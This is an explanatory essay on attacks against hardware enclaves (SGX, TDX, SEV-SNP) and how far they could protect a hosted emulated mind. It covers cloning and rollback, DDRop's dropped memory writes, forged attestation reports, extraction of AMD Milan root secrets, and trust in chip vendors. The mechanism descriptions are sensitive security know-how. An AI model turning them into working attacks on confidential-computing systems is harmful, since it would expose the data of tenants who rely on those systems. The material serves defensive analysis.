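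A public blockchain can also serve as a shared counter. Nine of the 72 SGX applications that Briongos and colleagues examined relied on a distributed ledger to prevent forking. Confirming a ledger entry may take seconds or longer. Ten seconds would be nearly three subjective hours for a mind running at a thousand times human speed, so the mind could use a ledger to record its saved states but not each sentence it heard.

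### Two enclaves with one identity

A counter that blocks old files does not necessarily stop the host from running two copies of the latest file at the same time. Briongos, Karame and colleagues studied this type of attack on SGX in *No Forking Way* (2023), and their 2026 paper gives the full analysis.

SGX prevents a host from copying a running enclave, because the processor blocks each enclave from using encrypted pages that belong to another. Sealing also prevents a host from opening the saved state on a different machine. But the host can start as many enclaves from the same program as one machine's resources allow. These enclaves all have the same identity and therefore the same sealing key, so each can read any secret that another has saved. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell them apart.

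Briongos and colleagues found that 14 of the 72 applications were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven had no protection against forking. The other three used monotonic counters that stopped rollback but not cloning, because two enclaves can open the same current file before either saves a new one. To prevent this, an enclave has to raise the counter when it starts and keep checking that nothing else has raised it since. One application, Proof of Luck, prevented cloning by claiming every counter on the machine at startup, which left none for other programs.

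The attacks took three forms, and each has a parallel for a hosted mind. The host attacked in-memory databases by sending different customers to different clones, so that one customer never saw another's changes. A mind's friends could be talking to separate copies, each of which believed it was the only one. The host attacked programs that save their state by collecting several valid saved states and choosing which to load next. It could run a mind through the same afternoon twice and keep the more obedient version. The third attack targeted programs that hid each customer's requests among everyone else's. Splitting the customers among clones left each with fewer people to hide among. Cloning a mind that carried confidential messages for a group could expose the group's members in the same way.

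The 2023 paper also presented a defense called CloneBuster, which works like Prime+Probe but protects the enclave. The enclave repeatedly fills part of the cache and times its reads. Its clones use the same part, so slow reads suggest that another clone is running. On a scale where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms, the detector scored up to 0.99, even alongside a program that used the cache heavily. CloneBuster added about 800 lines of code.

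CloneBuster doesn't prevent rewinding, and it detects clones only when they compete for a cache at the same time. A host could probably avoid detection by pausing one copy while it ran the other. The host might have to alternate between them anyway, since a mind that filled a server's memory would leave no room for a second copy.

### How DDRop brings back old memory

Counters for saved files don't protect the data a mind is using now. The server versions of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory but don't check that it is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how a host could exploit this with an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory.

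When a processor stores a new value, it sends a write command to the memory module, which checks the command for transmission errors. The DDRop interposer causes such an error, so the module discards the command. The interposer also blocks the module's error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old value stays in memory, and because it was encrypted with the right key for that address, it decrypts correctly the next time the processor reads it.

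According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5 memory through an interposer. Passive devices such as TEE.fail only recorded the traffic, and Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses does not work with DDR5's commands. DDRop also runs at full memory speed, so a trustee could not detect it by measuring that speed from inside the enclave. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the device, and can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

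On TDX, DDRop takes control of the page tables that only Intel's TDX module is supposed to edit. When the host supplies memory for a new table, the module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so data the attacker left there earlier becomes the table. The attacker's own protected machine can then use any physical address in the server, including those in someone else's enclave. The attack works every time and doesn't require a flaw in the victim's software.

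The attackers could then turn on debug mode in a victim's machine. Debug mode lets a host read a guest's memory, and TDX normally forbids it for guests with real secrets. The attackers did not have the victim's encryption key, so whatever they wrote over the debug setting decrypted to random bits. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on, so at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Once debug mode was on, the hypervisor copied the victim's memory in plain text and restored the original encrypted setting. The victim kept running, and its attestation looked the same as before.

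A host could copy an entire mind this way. If one interposer per server were enough, parts for all 8,000 servers would cost about $1.3 million. The host could then remove any counter check from the copy and run it as often as they liked. A counter in an enclave therefore protects a mind only while the enclave also keeps its contents secret.

The team also forged attestations. They started their own protected machine, running a program of their choice, and used the altered page tables to replace its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. When the machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module included the false measurement in a valid report. TEE.fail had forged reports with a stolen key, but here Intel's own system issued them. A trustee who received such a report could be misled into sending a mind to an emulator with a back door.

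TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which detects changes made with a different machine's key. The team demonstrated the debug-mode attack only in the default mode, logical integrity. A trustee should insist on cryptographic integrity, but it would not prevent the forged measurements, because in that attack the attackers change a machine that uses their own key.

DDRop can also make SEV-SNP guests keep running on old data. The forged attestations were on TDX, but BadRAM and Battering RAM had already defeated SEV-SNP's attestation on older memory.

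De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it. A fix seems unlikely because Intel and AMD treat attacks through a device on the memory bus, called an interposer, as out of scope. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could install an interposer in a server during delivery or under a legal order.

Hosts have sometimes been able to restore old data in AMD's enclaves without touching the hardware. *CacheWarp* (2024) described a way to interrupt an SEV-SNP guest and discard changes that were still in the processor's cache, leaving the guest with the previous values. AMD issued a microcode update. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report of another flaw, in which a hypervisor can change a setting so that AMD's security processor misses recent changes in the cache. When the security processor then copies a page of the guest's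 memory, the guest can lose its latest updates.

### Where to keep the counter

DDRop would defeat a version of Christiano's device built as a small enclave on the host's server, with its signing key and counter in ordinary enclave memory. Suppose the counter is at 41. The enclave signs the host's first question with 41 and raises the counter to 42. The new value is first held only in the processor's cache, but the host can force the processor to write it to memory, and the interposer drops that write. When the enclave next reads the counter, it gets 41 and signs a second question with the same number.

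The host now has two valid versions of input 41, and it can make as many more as it wants by repeating the process. Each time the host restores the mind, the signature and the number both pass the home's checks. The chance of disclosure would return to 63% after 1,000 conversations, as if there were no counter.

Cloning could defeat the same design without an interposer. If an SGX enclave sealed its signing key and counter to disk, the host could start two copies. Both would load the counter value 41, and each would sign a different question.

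Dropped writes could also affect the mind directly. If an emulator stored a new memory by changing the strength of certain connections, a host that dropped those changes might make the mind forget a conversation without restarting it. This would be harder than resetting a counter, because the host would have to find the right changes, which would be spread across many memory modules. Dropping only some of them could leave the mind confused.

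A separate chip that kept the counter in its own permanent memory would avoid both problems, as long as nobody could rewind or copy the chip. It would not need a secure connection to the server, because the host could not change a signed input without invalidating the signature. The chip would only have to protect a key and a number, which is much easier than protecting 8,000 terabytes of memory. Keeping the server in a room that the mind's trustee controls would also make an interposer harder to install.

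The separate chip would not stop a host from using DDRop on the rest of the enclave to copy the mind or remove the signature check. The mind would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could sign two questions with the same number if it had kept a copy of the secret key.

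## Checking the enclave's identity and the trust placed in the chip vendor

A trustee who sends a mind's data to an enclave relies on a signed report to show that the enclave is real. The signature is meaningful only if the vendor put a secret into the chip, guarded any copy of that secret, and wrote firmware that fills in the report correctly. In 2026 researchers obtained false reports with valid signatures in several ways, some without opening the server.

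### From a fused secret to a signed report

Intel's TDX uses SGX to sign its reports, so its chain of keys starts with the secrets in an SGX chip. The factory records these permanently by blowing tiny fuses in the chip. Costan and Devadas explain that Intel generates one of them, the provisioning secret, in its own facility and keeps a copy. The chip generates the other, the seal secret, and Intel says it keeps no copy. SGX enclaves encrypt their stored files with keys that depend on the seal secret, so Intel cannot decrypt those files if its account is true.

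An enclave written by Intel derives a certification key from the provisioning secret and the machine's patch level. Intel can compute the matching public key from its own copy of the secret and issue a certificate that leads back to Intel's root certificate. (Servers with several processors create shared keys at first startup and register them with Intel.) The quoting enclave then creates an attestation key, which the first enclave signs with the certification key. Foreshadow's forgeries used a stolen attestation key, and TEE.fail's used a stolen certification key.

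When a protected virtual machine requests a report, the processor adds a code that only the same physical machine can check, and the quoting enclave checks this code before signing the report. The trustee checks the measurement, the random number and each signature up to Intel's root, makes sure that Intel has not revoked any of the keys, and compares the patch level with a list that Intel publishes.

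AMD's chain for SEV-SNP is shorter. As Asad and colleagues describe it, the chip's secure processor derives a signing key from a fused secret and the current firmware versions. AMD certifies that key with a product-family key, and certifies the family key with its root key, which it keeps in dedicated security hardware. The signed report is about one kilobyte long and includes the measurement, the chip's identity, the firmware versions, and whether debug mode is allowed. The latest format also lists which security fixes are active, because a machine can have new firmware without a particular fix turned on.

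AMD designed the signing key to prevent a host from installing old, vulnerable firmware and passing it off as new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain the method. Simplified to one layer of firmware, it is

S(255) = root secret, and S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

where v is the firmware's version number and H is a hash function. Firmware at version v receives only S(v), from which the signing key comes. Version 3 can calculate S(2) by hashing S(3), but it would have to reverse the hash to find S(4). An attacker who breaks version 3 should therefore be unable to sign a report for version 4.

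AMD probably keeps the root secret of every chip, or something equivalent. Its certificate service can supply a certificate for new firmware years after a chip is sold, so it must be able to find the matching public key. On older chips the key depends on four version numbers, each with 256 possible values. That allows about 4 billion keys per chip, which would be impractical to calculate in advance.

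For cloud companies that do not want reports to identify individual chips, AMD offers a signing key based on a seed that it keeps for each company. A mind's trustee should refuse the resulting reports because, without the chip's identity, the trustee cannot compare the machine with a list of approved processors.

| Secret | What it leads to | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's provisioning secret | Keys that certify reports | The chip, and Intel by its own account |
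| Intel's seal secret | Storage keys for SGX enclaves | Only the chip, by Intel's account |
| AMD's root secret for each chip | Signing keys and, if the guest chooses, storage keys | The chip, and probably AMD |
| AMD's seed for each cloud company | Signing keys for reports that hide the chip's identity | AMD, which supplies keys to the company's machines |
| AMD's memory key for each guest | The guest's encrypted memory | Only the chip, which generates it at random |

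The vendor's copies of chip secrets matter most when a mind is being loaded into an enclave. Someone with a copy of a chip's signing secret could forge a report and receive the mind's data, but could not use that secret to decrypt the memory of a guest already running. Stored data is at greater risk on AMD's machines, because a guest can request a storage key derived from the same secret as the signing key. A mind's trustee should use a storage key from another source.

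Outsiders cannot confirm that Intel kept no copy of the seal secret, because the chips would behave exactly the same if the factory had recorded every secret.

### False measurements with genuine signatures

*Fabricked* makes AMD's secure processor sign a false report. AMD's modern server processors consist of several pieces of silicon connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The motherboard's startup firmware, which the host controls, sets the rules for devices.

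*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) identified two faults in this arrangement. The secure processor didn't check that the startup firmware had locked the rules, and the network applied the rules for devices first when the secure processor wrote to memory. A host could therefore leave the rules unlocked and add one that sent the secure processor's writes to the wrong place.

The attackers did this while the secure processor was setting up the table that records who owns each page of memory. The writes never reached the table, so it lacked the entries that normally stop the hypervisor from changing it. The hypervisor could then alter records that only the secure processor should control, including a guest's measurement.

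To forge a report, the team started a harmless guest and copied its encrypted measurement. They then started a malicious guest and replaced its measurement with the copy. The secure processor signed a report containing the harmless guest's measurement, and the forgery worked every time.

The team also turned on debug mode in a guest that had already passed attestation. They used the same trial and error as the DDRop team, which forged reports on Intel's machines. Over 1,006 trials, turning on debug mode took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The host could then have the secure processor decrypt any of the guest's memory. The guest could not detect the failed attempts or the change.

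AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes from November and December 2025 and the version numbers that an attestation report must contain to show that they are installed. It gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, based on a high risk of tampering and no loss of confidentiality. A trustee who relied on that score could badly underestimate the danger, because the researchers were able to read a guest's entire memory.

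*Mior* redirected the same kind of write to the memory of a graphics card that the researchers controlled. According to The Hacker News, they did this because they believe the secure processor reads its values back as a further check, and the card could return the expected values. Startup finished without errors, but part of the real table remained unprepared.

The debug-mode attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and a separate test produced false measurements in signed reports. Both worked with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. The team tested one fifth-generation chip and considers the two previous generations potentially affected. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware, as well as a device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) describes it as a software-only attack, and AMD explicitly treats the startup firmware as untrusted in its security guarantees.

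*Mior* is a separate flaw that the fix for *Fabricked* does not address. AMD lists secure-processor firmware for *Mior* dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. In early December, a trustee therefore could not assume that a fully updated AMD server had the complete fix.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes such attacks as a new class and attributes them to internal networks designed for performance rather than for the security that enclaves need. *Fabricked* has not been tested on Intel's chips. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study those chips but found the relevant checks undocumented, so the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that the chips are safe.

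### Proof of an update that never happened

A valid report can also give a false patch level. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan, AMD's third generation of server chips and the first to support SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host's software but no special equipment or physical access.

The attackers first had to run their own code on the secure processor. On AMD's Milan processors, the signature covers the encrypted form of certain old firmware but not the decrypted result. Changing the decryption key therefore changes the program that runs without invalidating the signature. AMD had disclosed this weakness in 2021. It couldn't change the permanent startup code in chips already sold, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number of later releases.

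That should have contained the damage. An attacker could still install the old firmware and take control of the secure processor, but would receive only the old version's secret. The hash chain would prevent them from signing reports for newer versions.

Shen and Qin bypassed the chain by changing the fuses. AMD had blocked software from reading the root secret but not from writing to the fuses that store it. Blowing a fuse permanently sets its bit to 1, so the researchers could tell whether a bit had been 0 by blowing its fuse and checking whether the chip's signing key changed. Repeating the test for all 256 bits would reveal the whole secret. The chip has to restart for each test, so if each restart took five minutes, all 256 tests would take about 21 hours.

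Their other method used an undocumented feature that lets someone replace AMD's public key in the fuses with their own. The researchers could then sign firmware numbered 255. In the formula above, S(255) is the root secret itself, so they obtained it from the chip.

An attacker with the root secret could sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released, so a report that a Milan chip is fully updated no longer proves that it is. A host could extract the secret before a trustee contacted the machine, then use it to sign forged reports on another computer. Requiring a particular chip identity would not help, because the secret belongs to that chip. The attacker could probably also calculate any storage keys that guests had derived from the secret.

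AMD published a notice about the first stage of the attack in May 2026. It told the researchers that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the extraction itself, because an attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD overlooked the purpose of the version numbers, which were supposed to limit the damage when a host brings back an old flaw.

A trustee can avoid the problem by refusing Milan chips. AMD's newer chips also check the decrypted firmware, and their certificates come from different family keys, so a secret from Milan cannot produce a valid report for them. These differences do not prove that the newer chips protect their fuses properly. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan.

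### A valid report from the wrong machine

Even an accurate report may describe a machine other than the one the trustee meant to reach. Services often combine attestation with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections, by including a value linked to the connection in the report.

This arrangement checks the enclave's software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how an attacker can silently divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

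An attack on a mind might begin with a server whose attestation key someone has already stolen. When the trustee tries to connect to a carefully chosen data center, the attacker redirects the connection to that server. The server presents a report that has the right measurement, is linked to the server's own connection, and is signed with a genuine key. Every check passes, so the trustee encrypts the mind's data for the attacker.

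Better links between reports and connections can stop a different trick, in which the attacker obtains a report from an honest enclave and uses it for another connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes including the value

b = H(role, group, Y)

in the report. Y is the temporary public value that the server creates for that connection, and the other two entries identify the server's role and the type of mathematics in use. The client sees Y when it connects, so it can calculate b and compare. A report made for another connection would have a different Y. But a compromised server that can sign its own reports can simply include its own Y.

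*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone could physically attack. It proposes having a trusted organization vouch for the machine, which would work if the mind trusted that organization. If the mind feared its cloud company, the trustee would need to check the chip's identity against an independent list, as with the location checks that followed TEE.fail. But *Mior* and the Milan attack show that a host may not need physical access to obtain false reports from a chip on the list.

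### What a vendor has to do, and its record

Chip vendors have made many serious mistakes, and they have considerable power to betray their customers. No public evidence shows that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has deliberately put a backdoor in an enclave. This is only limited reassurance, because a well-made backdoor could look like an ordinary flaw or stay hidden.

Vendors need to design the chip soundly, but the record so far is mostly one of mistakes. *Fabricked* depended on a missing check for a lock, and the Milan attack on missing write protection. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing lock, which could let a host's administrator run code on the secure processor. The repetition suggests that AMD's reviews were not reliably catching this kind of error.

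AMD's February 2026 bulletin disclosed another flaw, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, that could let a privileged attacker turn on a debugging interface inside the chip. Engineers need such interfaces to test chips, and AMD said that internal and external audits had found the problems in the bulletin. For a customer, though, a debugging interface with weak access controls is as dangerous as a deliberate backdoor.

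Users have to trust the chip vendor to handle device secrets honestly, because a vendor with a copy of a chip's signing secret could impersonate that chip without breaking the chip's security. Nobody has shown that Intel or AMD has done this. Any employee or intruder who could reach the stored copies could do the same.

An enclave's users trust the chip vendor to sign only honest microcode, because a malicious update could undermine the enclave from below. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that outsiders could make their own microcode updates for AMD processors (CVE-2024-56161). AMD had needed a hash function but used a method that is secure only with a secret key, and it had taken the key from a published example. This let the researchers construct a different update that passed the same signature check.

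They demonstrated the flaw by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. A similar change could make a mind's new encryption keys predictable. AMD rated the flaw high severity and acknowledged that it could remove SEV's protection from a guest. The fix requires new microcode and, on some machines, new SEV firmware so that a guest can verify the fix through attestation. AMD's mistake gave outsiders a power that only AMD should have had. There is no evidence that AMD signed a malicious update itself.

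A trustee checking an enclave's identity relies on the chip vendor to certify only genuine chips. Intel or AMD could issue a certificate for a key that had never been inside a chip, and a trustee checking that certificate would see nothing wrong. Neither company is publicly known to have knowingly certified a fake enclave. In the known forgeries, attackers either stole the secrets of genuine chips or changed the contents of genuine reports.

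**Vendors should disclose flaws and revoke compromised keys promptly.** Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about *Fabricked* on 3 August 2025. AMD released its first fix on 26 November and published its notice on 14 April 2026, more than eight months after the report. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready is normal practice and usually protects customers. With enclaves, however, the cloud companies that must install the fix may be the attackers, and Schlüter and colleagues point out that these companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do.

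A hostile cloud company could therefore spend those months copying minds. A vendor could reduce the risk by warning customers' trustees at the same time, without giving details, so that they could suspend any minds at risk. But the warning would also alert other attackers, and suspending a mind has drawbacks.

AMD has sometimes done more than its stated guarantees require. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that falls outside SEV-SNP's guarantees because it needs physical access, but AMD issued fixes anyway. AMD's reply about the Milan extraction is a less encouraging precedent.

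A mind that relies on attestation needs the vendor to keep the service running. The mind might expect to live for centuries, but vendors support chip products for much less time. Intel closed an older SGX attestation service in April 2025, after announcing the date in advance. Tom's Hardware noted that the plan to end SGX came only five years after Intel brought the technology to its mainstream servers. SGX support is due to end in the early 2030s, so a mind moving into an SGX machine now could count on only about five years of support.

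The end of SGX also affects TDX, which currently uses an SGX enclave to sign its reports. Future chips will need a replacement for that enclave, which trustees will have to examine from scratch. Ending a product with years of notice is not misconduct, but a mind that cannot move in time could lose access to its sealed memories or remain on hardware that no longer receives fixes. AMD has already declined to fix one flaw because, according to its *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026), the affected processors come from much older product lines and no longer receive security updates.

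**Resisting or revealing state compulsion.** In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. American lawmakers had also proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

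The episode shows that governments value control over chips and that rival states don't accept a vendor's denial as proof. It doesn't establish misconduct by Nvidia, because the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The two governments also had opposite interests in what Nvidia's chips should be able to do.

Other industries provide firmer evidence about state pressure. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess an iPhone's passcode. Apple refused publicly, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in. A government could similarly order a chip vendor to sign special microcode, but the vendor might be legally banned from telling anyone.

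A government may also own the vendor. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it and weakened its products. Journalists revealed the full arrangement in 2020, decades after it began. This is a proven case of the misconduct a hosted mind would fear, although it did not involve enclaves. The table lists ways a dishonest chip vendor could act and whether a trustee would probably notice.

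| Duty | What a dishonest vendor could do | Could a trustee notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | Leave a deliberate weakness in the chip | Perhaps, if researchers found it, but it could pass for a mistake |
| Device secrets | Use stored copies to forge reports | Probably not |
| Microcode | Sign a special update for one machine | Only with a copy of the update or evidence of its effects |
| Certificates | Certify a key that is not in any chip | Not from the certificate alone |
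| Disclosure | Keep a flaw secret for a favored customer or state | Only if someone else found or leaked it |
| Continued service | Withhold certificates or updates | Yes, but possibly too late to move |
| State compulsion | Comply in secret | Probably not |

### Publishing the design

Outsiders would depend less on the vendor's assurances if they could study everything that runs beneath an enclave. Dohrmann (2024) notes in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* that AMD published parts of its SEV firmware in August 2023. Reviewers then found flaws, some caused by typing errors and poor input checks. Schlüter and colleagues used published code to investigate *Fabricked* and urged AMD to publish more.

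Publishing the code helps attackers too, but if it stays closed, a hosted mind can only hope that nobody else has found its flaws. The code AMD published was missing a file needed to understand an important setting, though the file turned up elsewhere, and the version that Schlüter and colleagues studied was older than current firmware. Outsiders cannot know that the published code matches the file AMD signs unless they can compile the complete code into that exact file.

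Microcode is harder to examine because vendors distribute it in encrypted form. *SKYFALL* used its attack to recover decrypted AMD microcode updates, which could help researchers see what those updates do. Publishing the code would be much safer than having customers depend on a security hole to inspect it.

A fully open processor would go further. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* describes the group's long-term aim of building one and its interest in existing academic designs, which it says have not found industrial use. One requirement is that the processor add no more overhead than TDX, which the document puts at about 5%. Even with such a processor, the mind would have to trust that the factory had built the published design.

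### Inspecting finished chips

Inspectors can check a factory's work by stripping a chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. In 2022 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this method on four chips containing 40 deliberate differences. They found 37 and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometers. Current server processors have much smaller features. The method also needs the design files, which vendors rarely share, and it may miss changes to the silicon's chemical treatment.

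Inspection destroys the chip, so a trustee can examine only a sample. Suppose the trustee buys 8,300 processors for the emulation in the earlier estimates, chooses 300 at random to destroy and uses the other 8,000. If 1% of the processors had a backdoor and the inspection always recognized it, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only one processor had a backdoor, the chance of selecting it would be 300 in 8,300, or less than 4%. One bad processor could be enough to steal a storage key shared by all the servers. Random selection is still worthwhile, because a vendor that wanted to target the mind would not know which chips the mind would run on. Buying the chips anonymously from ordinary stock would make targeting harder.

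Inspecting a chip cannot reveal whether the factory kept a copy of its secret. A better design would let the owner help create the secret. The chip could combine its own random number with one the mind's trustee supplied after purchase, so the factory would not know the final secret in advance. The vendor would then need a way to certify the new public key without learning the private one.

### Logging what the vendor signs

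A public log would make it harder for a vendor to secretly sign something meant for a single victim. Such logs already exist for website certificates. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, created hundreds of false ones. Browser makers later began requiring certificates to be publicly logged, so that website owners can look for any they did not request.

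These logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top hash. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies one neighboring hash per level, or about 30 for a log of a billion entries. Independent observers compare the top hashes they receive to check that the log shows everyone the same version.

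A chip vendor could publish a log of every certificate, firmware file and microcode update it signs. A mind's trustee would accept a machine only if everything it used appeared in the log, and researchers could examine the same files. A government could still force the vendor to sign a malicious update, but the vendor would have to publish it or risk having careful customers reject it.

AMD's current reports don't identify exactly which firmware is running. They give the firmware's version number but not a hash of its contents, and Shen and Qin note that AMD can release several files under one number. Shen and Qin discuss deriving the signing key partly from the firmware's exact contents, so that altered firmware would produce a different key. This would prevent two files from passing as the same version, but it would make updates somewhat less flexible.

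Logs offer little protection against a vendor that misuses an existing chip's secret. The vendor could forge a report containing only approved versions and a certificate already in the log. A log also doesn't show whether a published update is harmless. Someone has to read the update, and a subtle flaw might escape notice for years.

### Dividing trust among vendors

A common way to split a stored key among several vendors is to hide the key s in the equation of a line

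f(x) = s + a · x

where a is a random number and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. An Intel enclave receives f(1), an AMD enclave receives f(2), and an enclave from a third vendor receives f(3). One value reveals nothing about s, because a line with any starting point could pass through it. Any two are enough. For example, 2 · f(1) − f(2) = s.

Suppose each vendor's enclave has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail is

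3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Requiring all three values would reduce the risk of theft to 0.1%, but the mind would lose its key if any one vendor's enclave became permanently unavailable. If each enclave had a 1% chance of this a year, the mind would have about a 3% chance a year of losing the key, compared with 0.03% if any two values were enough.

Real failures are not fully independent. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD machines because the companies made similar compromises in encrypting memory. Vendors may also use the same factory or fall under the same government. Three American companies would offer much less protection against an American court order than the formula suggests.

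Dividing the key also fails if all the enclaves release their shares on the basis of one vendor's report. Suppose the mind is about to start on an AMD server, and the Intel enclave and the third vendor's enclave each send their share after checking the server's report. If the host has forged that report with a stolen AMD secret, both shares go to the attacker, even though the hardware that sent them is working correctly. Releasing a share should therefore also require something the attacker cannot produce with AMD's secret, such as approval from a trustee who has inspected the machine.

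Dividing the stored key no longer helps once the mind is running. On the same assumptions, a mind running on one vendor's chips would have a 10% chance of exposure in a year. If different parts of it ran on two vendors' chips, the chance that at least one part leaked would rise to 19%. A mind that uses an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU already faces this added risk, because a serious flaw in either could expose it.

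Secure multi-party computation could in principle divide trust between two vendors while the mind runs. Each number in the mind's state would exist only as two random-looking parts, one on each vendor's chip. The chips could add numbers without communicating but would have to exchange messages to multiply them. A simple method sends two masked values in each direction for every multiplication. At 8 bytes per value and 10^15 multiplications a second, each of 8,000 servers would have to send about 2 terabytes a second, roughly 20 times the capacity of an 800-gigabit network connection.

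Even that estimate assumes an emulator that updates only the neurons that fire, so hiding the mind's activity from both chips could take another 1,000 times as much work. Processing many multiplications together could greatly reduce the traffic, but nobody has run anything close to a mind this way. For now, a mind could divide its stored key among several vendors but would have to trust each chip that processed its thoughts.

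## Preparing for the next break

A trustee who makes every check described so far could still choose a machine with an undiscovered flaw. Past attacks give some idea of how often that happens and how well vendors can recover. The table lists the main published attacks by year. "Host's software" means control of the operating system or hypervisor.

| Year | Attack | Enclaves affected | Access needed | What the attacker got | What fixed it |
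|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page-fault tracking | SGX prototypes | Host's software | Text and images, from access patterns | Changes to each program |
| 2018 | Foreshadow | SGX | Any program on the machine | Memory contents, attestation keys | Microcode, with HyperThreading off |
| 2018 | SgxPectre | SGX | Host's software | Memory contents, sealing keys | Changes to each program, and microcode |
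| 2019 | ZombieLoad | SGX | Other software on the same core | Data passing through the processor | Microcode, with HyperThreading off |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | SGX | Host's software | Wrong results, keys | Microcode |
| 2020 | CacheOut | SGX | Host's software | Memory contents, attestation keys | Microcode |
| 2020 | PLATYPUS | SGX | Any program on the machine | Keys | Microcode |
| 2020 | VoltPillager | SGX | Physical | Wrong results, keys | Nothing on existing machines |
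| 2021 | CIPHERLEAKS | SEV | Host's software | Keys | An option for saved registers, then new processors |
| 2021 | Voltage fault in AMD's secure processor | SEV | Physical | Guest memory, signing secrets | Nothing on existing machines |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | SGX | Host's software | Memory contents | Microcode |
| 2023 | Downfall | SGX | Other software on the same core | Data passing through the processor | Microcode |
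| 2023 | CacheWarp | SEV-SNP | Host's software | Power to undo recent changes to memory | Microcode |
| 2024 | TDXdown | TDX | Host's software | Instruction counts | New TDX module, evaded in 2025 |
| 2024 | BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | False attestation | Firmware |
| 2025 | Forged microcode | SEV-SNP | Host's software | Control of how instructions behave | Microcode and firmware |
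| 2025 | TDXploit | TDX | Host's software | Single-stepping, an encryption key | Intel has announced a fix |
| 2025 | Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical | Memory contents, false attestation | Nothing on existing machines |
| 2025 | WireTap and TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical | Attestation keys, a guest's own keys | Nothing on existing machines |
| 2026 | TDXRay | TDX | Host's software | Text of prompts | Changes to each program |
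| 2026 | Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Host's software | Memory contents, false attestation | Firmware |
| 2026 | Root secret of AMD's Milan chips | SEV-SNP | Host's software | False patch levels | Replacing the chip |
| 2026 | PowerHooK | SEV | Host's software | Keys | A setting that restricts energy readings |
| 2026 | SKYFALL | SEV-SNP | Host's software | Registers, disk key, some memory | Microcode |
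| 2026 | Mior | SEV-SNP | Host's software | Memory contents, false attestation | Firmware, partly due in December |
| 2026 | DDRop | TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical | Memory contents, false attestation | Nothing on existing machines |

Of the six entries that need physical access, only BadRAM got a fix that existing machines could install. Vendors or programmers could mitigate most of the entries that don't need physical access, though the fix for TDXdown lasted only about a year.

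Known flaws in a given chip also accumulate as it ages. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, matched attacks to eight generations of Intel processors. By 2023 the oldest generation, from 2015, had nine flaws that called for new microcode. Intel supplied it for eight of them but not for Downfall, which appeared after Intel had stopped supporting those chips. Newer chips avoided some of the old flaws, but ÆPIC Leak affected only the two most recent generations.

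### What the list leaves out

The dates show when researchers published an attack, which may be years after it became possible. Foreshadow worked on chips that Intel had been selling since 2015, so anyone who found the flaw early had up to three years to use it.

A spy agency or criminal who discovered such a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. No one has a reliable count of attacks outside laboratories either, because many leave nothing in the logs and the victim would probably never know.

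The table is also a poor guide to whether enclaves are becoming less secure. Seven of the 26 entries are from 2026, but researchers have recently turned to TDX and SEV-SNP, which are newer than SGX and had received less scrutiny.

### How a vendor restores trust

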